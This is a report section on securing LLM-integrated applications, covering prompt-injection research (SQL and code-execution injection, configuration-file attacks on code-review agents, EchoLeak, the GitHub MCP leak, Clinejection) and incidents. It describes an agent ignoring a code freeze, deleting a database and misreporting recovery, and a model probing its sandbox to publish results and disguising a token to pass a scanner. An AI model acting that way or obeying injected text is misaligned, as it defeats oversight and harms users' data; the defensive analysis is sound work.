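### Access rules written as prompt text

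The shop's 50-pound limit is an access rule written as prompt text. A developer who writes a rule this way assumes the model will apply it to every request, including requests from people who want to break it.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested such rules on a job-listing website they had built. Its chatbot used LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. The model turned a user's question into a database query, LangChain ran the query, and the model wrote an answer from the result. In one test, they used the prompt to instruct the model to return only data about the user who was asking, and the application inserted that user's ID number.

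The rule worked at first. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users, and the database found none. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the restriction and fetched the address. The application already had the logged-in user's identity, but it passed this to the model in a sentence when code could have added it to every query.

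Another rule let the model read data but not change or delete it. The model followed this rule when a user crudely told it to ignore its instructions, but not when a longer message included a made-up record of the model already obeying. The researchers ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5, and both rules failed every time. Both also failed on the six other models they tested, including GPT-4.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried similar techniques on newer models without success. They then built an assistant for concert tickets, with one tool that fetched any web address the model supplied. The assistant ran on the same server as an administrative service that only programs on that machine could reach. They tested seven models in April 2026, first with no restriction and then with a prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the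 model to refuse all others.

| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded without the rule (of 40) | Planted review, without the rule (of 10) | Planted review, with the rule (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

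With the rule in the prompt, no direct attack succeeded on any model. But when an attacker hid instructions in a concert review, Llama disobeyed the rule in all ten trials. This doesn't show that the rule made Llama less safe, because the researchers also changed the review for this test, adding a claim that the list of permitted addresses had grown. It does show that a stranger's review could override the developer's rule. (The ten trials ran one after another in a single conversation, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate attempts.)

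The application's code was the same for all seven models, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model may weaken her access rules without editing them.

Adding more rules may not help much either. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) wrote three versions of the context (everything the model receives) for agents in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. The poor version was vague. The structured version had a clear role, well-described tools and reference material. The hardened version added conditions for refusing, thresholds for involving a human, confirmation before risky actions, and a separation between instructions and untrusted text. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 300 test conversations of 25 turns each.

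| Context | Rated guardrail coverage | Safety score | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.7 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 7.0 | 4.95 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.7 | 4.80 | 1.56 |

Better guardrail coverage correlated with better overall safety (0.44), but the structured context improved many things at once, so the correlation doesn't isolate the guardrails' effect. The drop from structured to hardened is small and may be due to chance. Bousetouane wrote all the contexts himself and works for the company behind the scoring software, which uses language models as judges. Still, even the hardened agents averaged more than one critical failure per conversation, far too many for rules that are supposed to control access.

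### What 407 system prompts contain

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyses 407 system prompts from 62 vendors to see what developers write in real products. The researchers gathered the prompts from four public collections in June and July 2026. About 370 remain after removing near-duplicates. A simple program sorted each paragraph of the prompts by its main subject.

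| Subject | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters | 2.1% |
| Injection boundaries | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The researchers conclude that these prompts are closer to configuration files than to statements of values. They counted 4,725 emphatic rules, with words such as NEVER or CRITICAL. Of these, 639 concerned the use of tools and 478 the safety of files and code, but only 56 concerned harmful content. The categories they list cover at most about half of the emphatic rules, so the rest could change this pattern. Still, the counts suggest that developers often use the prompt to tell an agent what it may do to files and how it may use its tools.

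To study defences against injection, the researchers took the longest prompt of each type from each vendor. In this subset, 35 of the 62 vendors used at least one text-based defence. Most relied only on an instruction not to reveal the prompt, which does nothing to stop injected text from triggering a refund. Seven vendors combined three or more defences, such as ranking the sources of instructions or labelling outside text as data.

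Four limits affect how far these figures can be trusted:

- Most of the prompts leaked or were reconstructed by enthusiasts, so they may be incomplete or altered. The researchers could compare five with versions that Anthropic had published. Four of the leaked files contained 76 to 94 percent of the official wording, and the fifth only 38 percent.
- The program classified 35 of 48 sampled paragraphs correctly, and only four of six in the tools category. Software, not independent human readers, supplied the answers used for this check.
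- Each paragraph counted wholly towards its main subject. A sentence about injections inside a long paragraph about tools therefore disappears from the 0.2 percent, even though one sentence may be enough to state a rule.
- More than half of the files come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may write prompts very differently from a small shop.

A more basic problem is that a prompt doesn't show the safeguards outside it. A vendor whose prompt doesn't mention injections may have neglected the problem, or may have restricted the agent so well in code that the prompt hardly needs to mention them.

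### One powerful credential for every user

Pedro and colleagues' chatbot sent all its queries to the database through a single login, which could read every table and run any command. Ordinary websites often share a login too, which is reasonably safe when programmers write the queries. On an order page, for example, the programmer fixes the query in advance, and the code fills in the logged-in customer's number. When a model writes the query, nothing limits it to that customer's data unless someone adds a restriction elsewhere. Without one, the developer is assuming that the model will use the login only for what the current user is allowed to do.

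Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a publicly reported case from 2025 that closely resembles the imaginary shop. A chatbot took an order number from the user's message and passed it to a look-up function, which returned the record without checking who owned the order. Anyone could get other customers' email and delivery addresses by asking about their orders. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot didn't limit how many a person could try.

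Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian label the user's message a prompt injection, but it was a straightforward request for an order's contact details, and the model complied. A model that followed its developer's instructions perfectly would have done the same, unless those instructions covered ownership and the application told the model who was asking. The look-up function needed an ownership check whether a model or a web form called it.

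A request's origin can serve as a shared credential, just as a password can. In the concert-ticket application, the administrative service accepted any request from its own machine. The assistant ran on that machine, so anyone who could influence which address it fetched could list or delete users. The researchers built this weakness deliberately, so it illustrates the design but doesn't show how common it is.

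### Model output passed unchecked to a database or interpreter

A model's output is only text until another program acts on it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, studied frameworks that answer a question by having a model write a program:

1. The framework inserts the user's question into a prompt template and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns code that should compute the answer.
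3. The framework runs the code on the application's server.
4. The application shows the user the result.

This design assumes that the code will be an honest attempt to answer the question. A user who injects instructions can instead make the model write code that reads private files or takes over the server. Running an attacker's chosen code on someone else's machine is called remote code execution (RCE).

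Liu and colleagues wrote a tool that searches a framework's source code for paths from the functions developers call to the commands that execute code. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed reading and writing arbitrary files. The frameworks' maintainers confirmed 17. Thirteen received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and six of those scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

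The researchers then tried their attacks on 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected, and succeeded on 17. They could execute code on 16 and inject database commands into the other. They had looked for applications with this design, so the one-third success rate can't be generalized to all LLM-integrated applications. The other 34 weren't necessarily safe, because an attack can fail even without a real safeguard if the model happens to respond differently that time.

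A developer can build in this weakness without knowing it. In LangChain, one call created an agent that answers questions about a table of data, and the command that ran the model's code was several layers below that call. Liu and colleagues also point out that conventional sandboxes, which confine a program so that it can't affect the rest of the machine, are bulky, and that strict ones can stop the framework from working properly.

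Applications that connect a model to a database have the same problem. Pedro and colleagues typed a command to delete the table of users into a chatbot that used LangChain's default prompt, and the chatbot deleted the table in all 30 trials. A parameterised query wouldn't have prevented this, because the model wrote the whole command and not just a value in it. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, also covers LlamaIndex, another framework. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues also write in *Words Become SQL* that companies increasingly connect AI assistants directly to databases.

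Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian extend the pattern to eight classic web vulnerabilities. They found documented cases for five and constructed the other three by analogy. In one documented case, an application passed the model's reply to a template engine, a program that builds pages and can run commands embedded in them. In another, a chat page displayed the reply as live web code, which could read the user's login data. In their analysis, the model usually passes an attacker's text to a component that accepts it without checking, rather than creating the flaw itself.

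### Secrets kept in the system prompt

Some developers put a secret in the prompt, such as a discount code that a shop's assistant can offer after a complaint, because the model needs it. Others treat the prompt itself as the secret because it describes internal rules or took months to perfect. Both groups rely on the model never to repeat text that it processes with every request.

The most common defence in the vendors' prompts was an order not to reveal the prompt, which shows the habit of treating it as secret. Patsakis and colleagues caution against seeing such orders as an effective boundary, because most of their corpus consists of leaked prompts. The warning is fair, but the corpus can't show how often such an order fails, since it contains few prompts that an attacker tried and failed to get.

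Ogundoyin and colleagues' study of 14,904 custom GPTs gives a better idea of the scale, because it examined assistants whether or not their prompts had leaked. It found that an attacker could obtain 92.2 percent of the prompts, but that figure includes prompts with nothing valuable in them. A leak may do no harm to a builder whose prompt only sets a friendly tone.

Patsakis and colleagues found no evidence of passwords or access keys in their corpus. An automated checker flagged four of the 407 files for possible secrets, but the researchers read them and found only instructions for handling such keys. Large AI companies may be more careful than most developers, so the result doesn't rule out the problem in smaller products.

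### Untrusted content and powerful tools in one context

An assistant that reads strangers' messages can do little harm if it has no tools. A developer who also gives it powerful tools is assuming that the model will treat everything it reads as information and never as a request.

On Pedro and colleagues' job website, an attacker posts a job listing with instructions hidden in its description. When another user asks the chatbot about available jobs, it reads the listing, changes the email address on that user's account to the attacker's, and answers the question without mentioning the change. The attack worked on four of the five models that could reliably run this kind of agent, though two of them revealed the change in their answers. The researchers couldn't reproduce the attack on GPT-4. The chatbot had to read job listings, but its task didn't require permission to change accounts.

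Many software projects now have a similar design. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automatically review proposed changes to code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website. The agent that reviews it can often run commands, post public comments and use a token that gives it access to the project. The paper uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The shop's assistant has the same combination in its order records, gift messages and email tool.

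The researchers ran 11 attack scenarios on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They used real but temporary GitHub projects and repeated each attack five times. Every provider's workflow failed at least one high-severity attack.

The most serious attacks used configuration files. Coding agents load files with particular names, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as standing instructions from the project's owner. The workflow copies the proposed change onto the machine before the agent starts, so if an outsider includes such a file in the proposal, the agent loads it as if the owner had written it.

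| Model | Attacks that worked from the proposal's text | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
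| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In one of these attacks, the outsider proposed security code with a known weakness and wrote in an accompanying configuration file that a different team reviewed such code. Claude left the weakness out of its review, though it reported the weakness when the file was absent. In another attack, the agent posted the project's token in a public comment. The standard step that copies the code had saved the token in a file the agent could read, so keeping the token out of the prompt didn't protect it.

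Many of these models were good at ignoring instructions in the text of a proposal but failed when the software presented a stranger's instructions as the owner's. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly might fail too, because the hierarchy requires it to obey the owner. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted, so a model's behaviour can partly make up for the software's mistake.

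A developer who tests for injections could still miss this weakness. The researchers checked whether three existing benchmarks, which use simulated tools, would detect 14 attacks that had worked in the real environment. One missed ten and the other two missed all 14, because the simulations didn't include details such as where the workflow stores its token.

In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Not all of these are exposed. The study covers only fully automated reviews, and some projects may require a maintainer's approval before the agent runs. The researchers also changed the setting that starts Google's workflow, so that the workflow had access to the project's secrets. Five failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 43 percent of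 the time could fail five times in a row. The providers may also have fixed some flaws since the researchers reported them.

### Unexamined trust in tool descriptions

A model uses a tool's description to decide when to call the tool and what to send. Bousetouane therefore counts tool descriptions as "behavioral instructions". An application that connects to someone else's tools typically adds their descriptions to the model's input, in OpenAI's case to the system message, so text from a third party can end up beside the developer's own rules. The developer assumes that the tool's author wrote an honest description and won't change it later.

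If the shop added a courier's tracking tool, the tool's description could contain an instruction to include the customer's full order history in every request. The model might well comply, and the customer would see only a delivery date.

There is less evidence for this habit than for the others. Huang and colleagues compared seven applications and found that some check tool descriptions less carefully than others, but the comparison doesn't show how many developers read the descriptions. Bousetouane rates tool descriptions on qualities such as clear names, well-defined inputs and guidance on when to use the tool, and a malicious description could do well on all of these. The configuration-file attacks in GitInject are the closest measured equivalent, because there too the software treats text as trustworthy because of where it appears, without checking who wrote it.

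### What the software reveals about its developer

A rule in a prompt may be the only safeguard or one of several, and someone who sees only the prompt can't tell which. For example, a coding agent's prompt might forbid deleting files while the program around it also blocks the deletion. Working attacks are stronger evidence. When Liu and colleagues executed code on 16 applications, they showed that no other safeguard had stopped them, but not why such a safeguard was missing.

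Developers may write such code because they trust the model, but haste and copying produce the same code. Developers who used LangChain's defaults, for example, never had to decide whether running the model's queries was safe, because the design they copied already ran them. The workflows in GitInject show that even experts can leave such gaps. Anthropic publishes figures on how often injections succeed against its models, so its engineers presumably know that Claude sometimes follows injected instructions. Yet Isbarov and colleagues could use an outsider's configuration file to control the review in a workflow based on Anthropic's published example.

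Some designs do allow a better guess. If the shop's developer writes the 50-pound limit only in the prompt, she has at least recognised that large refunds are a risk and chosen the model to prevent them. The developer of the order chatbot with no ownership check more likely never considered the risk. The history of a project's code could provide even better evidence. A change that deletes a check from the code and adds a rule to the prompt would be good evidence that the developer expected the model to do the same job.

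Even thousands of lines with NEVER or CRITICAL are weak evidence that developers trust models to obey, because a developer who fully trusted the model would have little reason to write in capitals. Many of the developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues added explicit rules after seeing a model get something wrong, so an emphatic rule may mark a place where the model has already failed. If nothing else protects the user's files, the application still depends on the model to obey that rule, even if its developer doubts that it will.

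## What has gone wrong in deployed products?

Researchers and companies have documented five incidents from 2025 and 2026 well enough to establish what a model had access to, what it did, and what changed afterwards. In three of them, an outsider used text to take control of the model. The other two had no attacker, and the model acted against an instruction it had clearly received. A sixth incident, at Meta, did more visible harm than any of these, but its cause is less certain.

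### A stranger's email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. It can read only what the employee asking could already open, a per-user limit that the shop's service account lacks. But an employee's inbox contains emails from strangers, and the design relied on the model to treat those emails as information and never as instructions.

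In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could get confidential data out of Copilot by sending one email. They named the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the data through it:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
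3. The model follows the email and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker.

The employee never has to click anything. Microsoft's three safeguards against this kind of attack all failed. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections, but the attacker had worded the email as a request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch a page from anywhere.

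The filter and the list of approved addresses were deterministic controls written in ordinary code, and they still had flaws. Engineers can find and fix flaws like these, but an attacker can keep rewording an email until a classifier misses it.

Microsoft finished its fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, in June. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These repairs limit what enters and leaves the model, and don't depend on the model getting better at recognising an injection.

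Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a production system. However, only researchers are known to have done this. The Hacker News found no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* cites Microsoft's statement that attackers didn't access sensitive user data.

### A public bug report and a private project

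GitHub publishes a connector that lets agents work with its website through the Model Context Protocol. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector uses the user's account, so the agent can read the user's private projects as well as public ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. The design relied on the model to read strangers' issues without following instructions in them, and to keep private material out of public view.

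Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that instructions planted in a GitHub issue can make an agent leak private data. The researchers set up an account with several private projects and a public one, a simple Pac-Man game, then posted an issue containing instructions for the agent. When the account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the private projects and published details from them in a proposed change to the public game. The details included the name of a private project, a plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. The researchers used demonstration projects, so the leak harmed nobody.

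The user had broken no rule and given no bad instruction. She had asked an ordinary question, and her own permissions did the damage.

Invariant Labs found no fault in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. Invariant recommends giving an agent access only to the projects it needs, and offers a rule that limits the agent to one project per session. Code enforces the rule by comparing the project named in each tool call with the one named in the previous call. This would have stopped the leak when the agent tried to move from the public issue to a private project, regardless of the issue's text. It would also block a legitimate task that needs two projects.

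Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces this rule, and it tested only one application and one model. Its claim that every agent using the connector is vulnerable, whatever the model, follows from the design and not from measurements. A newer model might well ignore this particular issue, but it would still have access to the private projects.

### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

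On 21 December 2025, the makers of the coding assistant Cline added an AI agent to sort issues in its public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. Sorting issues mostly means reading them and attaching labels, so the design relied on the model not to use its other permissions for anything beyond sorting.

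Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an outsider could use this agent to reach Cline's published software. The agent's workflow and the jobs that publish new versions shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and a publishing job that loaded them would expose its credentials, even if the agent didn't hold them.

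Somebody then published an unauthorised version. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) dates it to 17 February 2026 and attributes it to a compromised publishing token, a credential for releasing new versions. The release was identical to the previous one except for a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's machine. It stayed available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* puts the downloads at roughly 4,000.

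A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), judged the attack's overall impact low because the script installed OpenClaw without starting it. Still, thousands of machines may have received software their owners hadn't chosen, and the attacker could have delivered something much worse in the same way.

How the attacker got the token is a little less certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security researcher's investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test of the attack before he announced it and used it to steal the credentials. In a note that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan says he ran his own test on a copy of Cline's project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw on 17 February, eight days after Khan disclosed it. But Khan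 says the agent was vulnerable only until 9 February. If he is right, the attacker probably stole the token by then, and it still worked on the 17th.

Cline made three repairs, all of them changes to access. It removed the agent's workflow, revoked the token, and moved to a publishing method that gives each job a temporary credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. The order of the repairs mattered because removing the agent did not disable a token that someone had already taken. According to the investigation, Khan had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, more than six weeks before the unauthorised release.

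### Meta's support assistant

The closest real counterpart to the imaginary shop is Meta's AI Support Assistant, which helps people with their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that at the end of May 2026, attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Instructions for tricking the assistant into resetting passwords had begun to circulate on Telegram.

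*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of the attack. The attacker asked the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address. When the attacker typed the code into the chat, the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password, although the code proved only that he could read his own email.

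The attackers may not have needed a prompt injection, since their request was an ordinary one. Meta may have told the model to check who owned the account, in which case the model failed to do so. Or there may have been no such check, as with the order chatbot that gave out strangers' addresses. Instagram says it has fixed the problem, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, but that doesn't show whether it changed the prompt, the model or the permissions.

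Code that required confirmation from the account's existing address would have stopped the attack in either case. It would also have blocked people who had lost access to that address, who are probably among those who most need a support assistant.

### A code freeze that existed only in the conversation

Replit runs a platform on which an agent writes software from descriptions in English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the software business. He declared a code freeze, which bars all changes, and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and then deleted the production database, which held live data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

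SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze. Replit also used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The design relied on the model to honour the freeze and to avoid damaging live records while experimenting, even though the model had permission to delete everything.

The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it himself, so the loss was temporary. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but a model's explanation of its own output is poor evidence of the cause. Most other details also come from Lemkin, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

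Replit's main fix was to separate the development and production databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. This protects the data even if the model ignores repeated warnings. Replit also made it easier to restore old versions, gave the agent access to documentation on how to do so, and announced a planning mode that makes no changes. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a code freeze.

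The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. If it deletes a column or a table from the test database, publishing the application makes the same change to the production database. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection then depends on the user reading the warning.

### The model that published its results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Unlike Replit's agent, which had an open path to the live data, this model had to find one. OpenAI was using it in a limited, monitored trial and had not put it on sale.

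OpenAI tested a model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's written instructions, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted its result publicly.

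So OpenAI had relied on a sandbox as well as the instruction. Earlier models had also failed to stay with Slack, but they gave up on GitHub when they couldn't get out of the sandbox. The sandbox had a hole all along, though it had held against these less persistent models.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The harm was slight because only a useful research result leaked. But OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure, and the same flaw might have exposed something confidential.

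In another case, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a login token. The model disguised the token to get past the scanner, and said so in its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused access and made most of its changes to the model and its supervision. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them. It also turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

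When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but the period is short.

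OpenAI expects other companies to face the same difficulties. It also warns that failures missed in testing may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

### Failures with and without an attacker

The Copilot, GitHub and Cline incidents all depended on a model treating a stranger's text as an instruction. At Replit, the model disobeyed an order from Lemkin, who had the authority to give it, and deleted his database. A model that perfectly identified the source of all its input might still have done this.

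OpenAI's incident has elements of both. The model had clearly received the instruction about Slack, but broke it by following text from a third party. An attacker using prompt injection wants the same result, but in this case nobody wrote the contest's instructions to mislead the model.

These differences affect which safeguards would have helped.

| Safeguard | Copilot, GitHub and Cline | Replit and OpenAI |
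|---|---|---|
| A filter that looks for injections | Could stop some attacks, but missed the one on Copilot | No hostile text to find |
| Training the model to follow the right instructions | Makes failure less likely | Makes failure less likely |
| Permissions limited to the task | Would have stopped the GitHub leak and the Cline theft; Copilot needed most of its access | Would have stopped the Replit deletion, and the GitHub post if the model had no login that could write there |
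| Blocking routes out of the application | Would have stopped the Copilot leak, if the block had no gaps | Would have stopped the GitHub post, if the sandbox had no gaps; irrelevant to the Replit deletion |
| Backups and credentials that can be revoked | Limited the damage at Cline; can't recall leaked data | Restored Replit's data; couldn't recall OpenAI's result |

Better training would have reduced the risk in both groups but not eliminated it. Limits on permissions and outbound channels are the best candidates for preventing the harm in both, because they work even if nobody knows why the model misbehaved. OWASP uses the Replit deletion to make this argument in a 2026 report on agents. According to Help Net Security's summary, an attacker would use the same permissions that let the agent delete the database by mistake.

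A developer who gives a persistent agent a long task now has reason to test the barriers as carefully as if an attacker were inside, because a model that searches for an hour for a way past them is looking for gaps, as an attacker would. Weaker barriers may be enough to contain accidents when a model gives up on being blocked, as some did in OpenAI's sandbox.

Copilot is the hardest case for this approach. An assistant that answers questions about a company's documents has to read them, so its permissions can't be cut very far. Blocking every route by which data could leave requires getting every detail of the display right. Microsoft tried to do this with a filter and a list of approved addresses, but data could still get out.

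### How common are such failures?

Incidents like these show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often agents did the same work without trouble. Aim Labs and Invariant Labs were looking for weaknesses, and researchers who find none seldom publish. Visible damage also gets more attention. The owner of a deleted database soon notices, while a company that lost data through an image in a chat window might never find out.

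Incident collections have the same gaps and can add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back.

Some researchers have instead counted the malicious instructions that people plant on web pages for agents to find. Google searched an archive of public web pages and found that such instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint, a security company, found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The counts don't measure how many agents followed the instructions.

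Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, provide the best figures for GitHub. They searched about 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that a project's maintainers had set up to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs, much like Cline's. One in five mentioned the agent's actual tools or output fields by name, so the attacker had probably studied the project first.

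The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, but none after a simple deterministic filter stripped the hidden comments from the text.

Based on these numbers, attacks of this kind appear to be rare but deliberate. The numbers are a lower bound, because the search covered only hidden text. SafeDep reports that an attacker could have put the injection for Cline's agent in an issue's title, which everyone can see, and Nakibly and Babo would not have counted such an attack. It is also impossible to tell from a replay how many of the 43 succeeded against the real projects.

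The number of attacks that safeguards stopped is even harder to find. Microsoft's classifier may have blocked many emails, or hardly any, before Aim Labs got one past it. Companies occasionally publicise an attack they stopped. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Forever Security describes catching a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer before it did meaningful damage, but this is one firm's account of a single computer. To calculate a failure rate, companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents carried out, how many attacks they detected, and how many of each ended in a security failure.

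## Does asking the user for approval make up for it?

Like Replit, many companies that make agents use approval prompts for risky actions, so that the user can allow or refuse an action before the application takes it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63 percent required approval or warnings before risky actions, making this the most common safeguard in the survey.

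Approval prompts appeal to developers because nobody can predict everything an agent will need to do. A developer can leave the agent's permissions broad and let the user decide each case. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol similarly rely on the user's consent.

With an approval step, the design no longer relies on the model alone. If the model follows a stranger's instruction, the user can still refuse the action. Ordinary code can enforce this by holding the tool call until the user answers. But approval only helps if the user sees the action the program will actually carry out, understands its effect, and still pays attention after many earlier requests.

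The person asked for approval also has to want to prevent the harm. If a shop's AI assistant asks a customer to approve an 80-pound refund to herself, she will say yes, so the shop has to ask a member of staff to protect its own money. Asking the customer can protect her, for instance when a letter she pasted tells the assistant to send her order details to a second address.

### What the user sees

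Coding agents often ask permission to run a command, but even an expert may be unable to tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. It gives the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that assembles a program from its components. If an attacker has tampered with one component, the command can also read the user's secret keys and change their command-line settings, but the permission prompt shows only `cargo build`.

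The agent may not notice the damage either. Where the reports recorded an agent's reaction to harm, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A user who approved the command by mistake therefore can't count on the agent to tell them about the damage afterwards.

An approval prompt can also describe the next action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks suspicious, because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks normal. The user has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

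Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval prompts help. They had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent that worked with email, documents and purchases. Each person saw one of four versions of the prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
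| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the conventional short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information helped a lot, but it roughly doubled the time per decision and made the work feel considerably more demanding. Reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short prompts and about 55 with the prompts that include a summary. The summary's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance.

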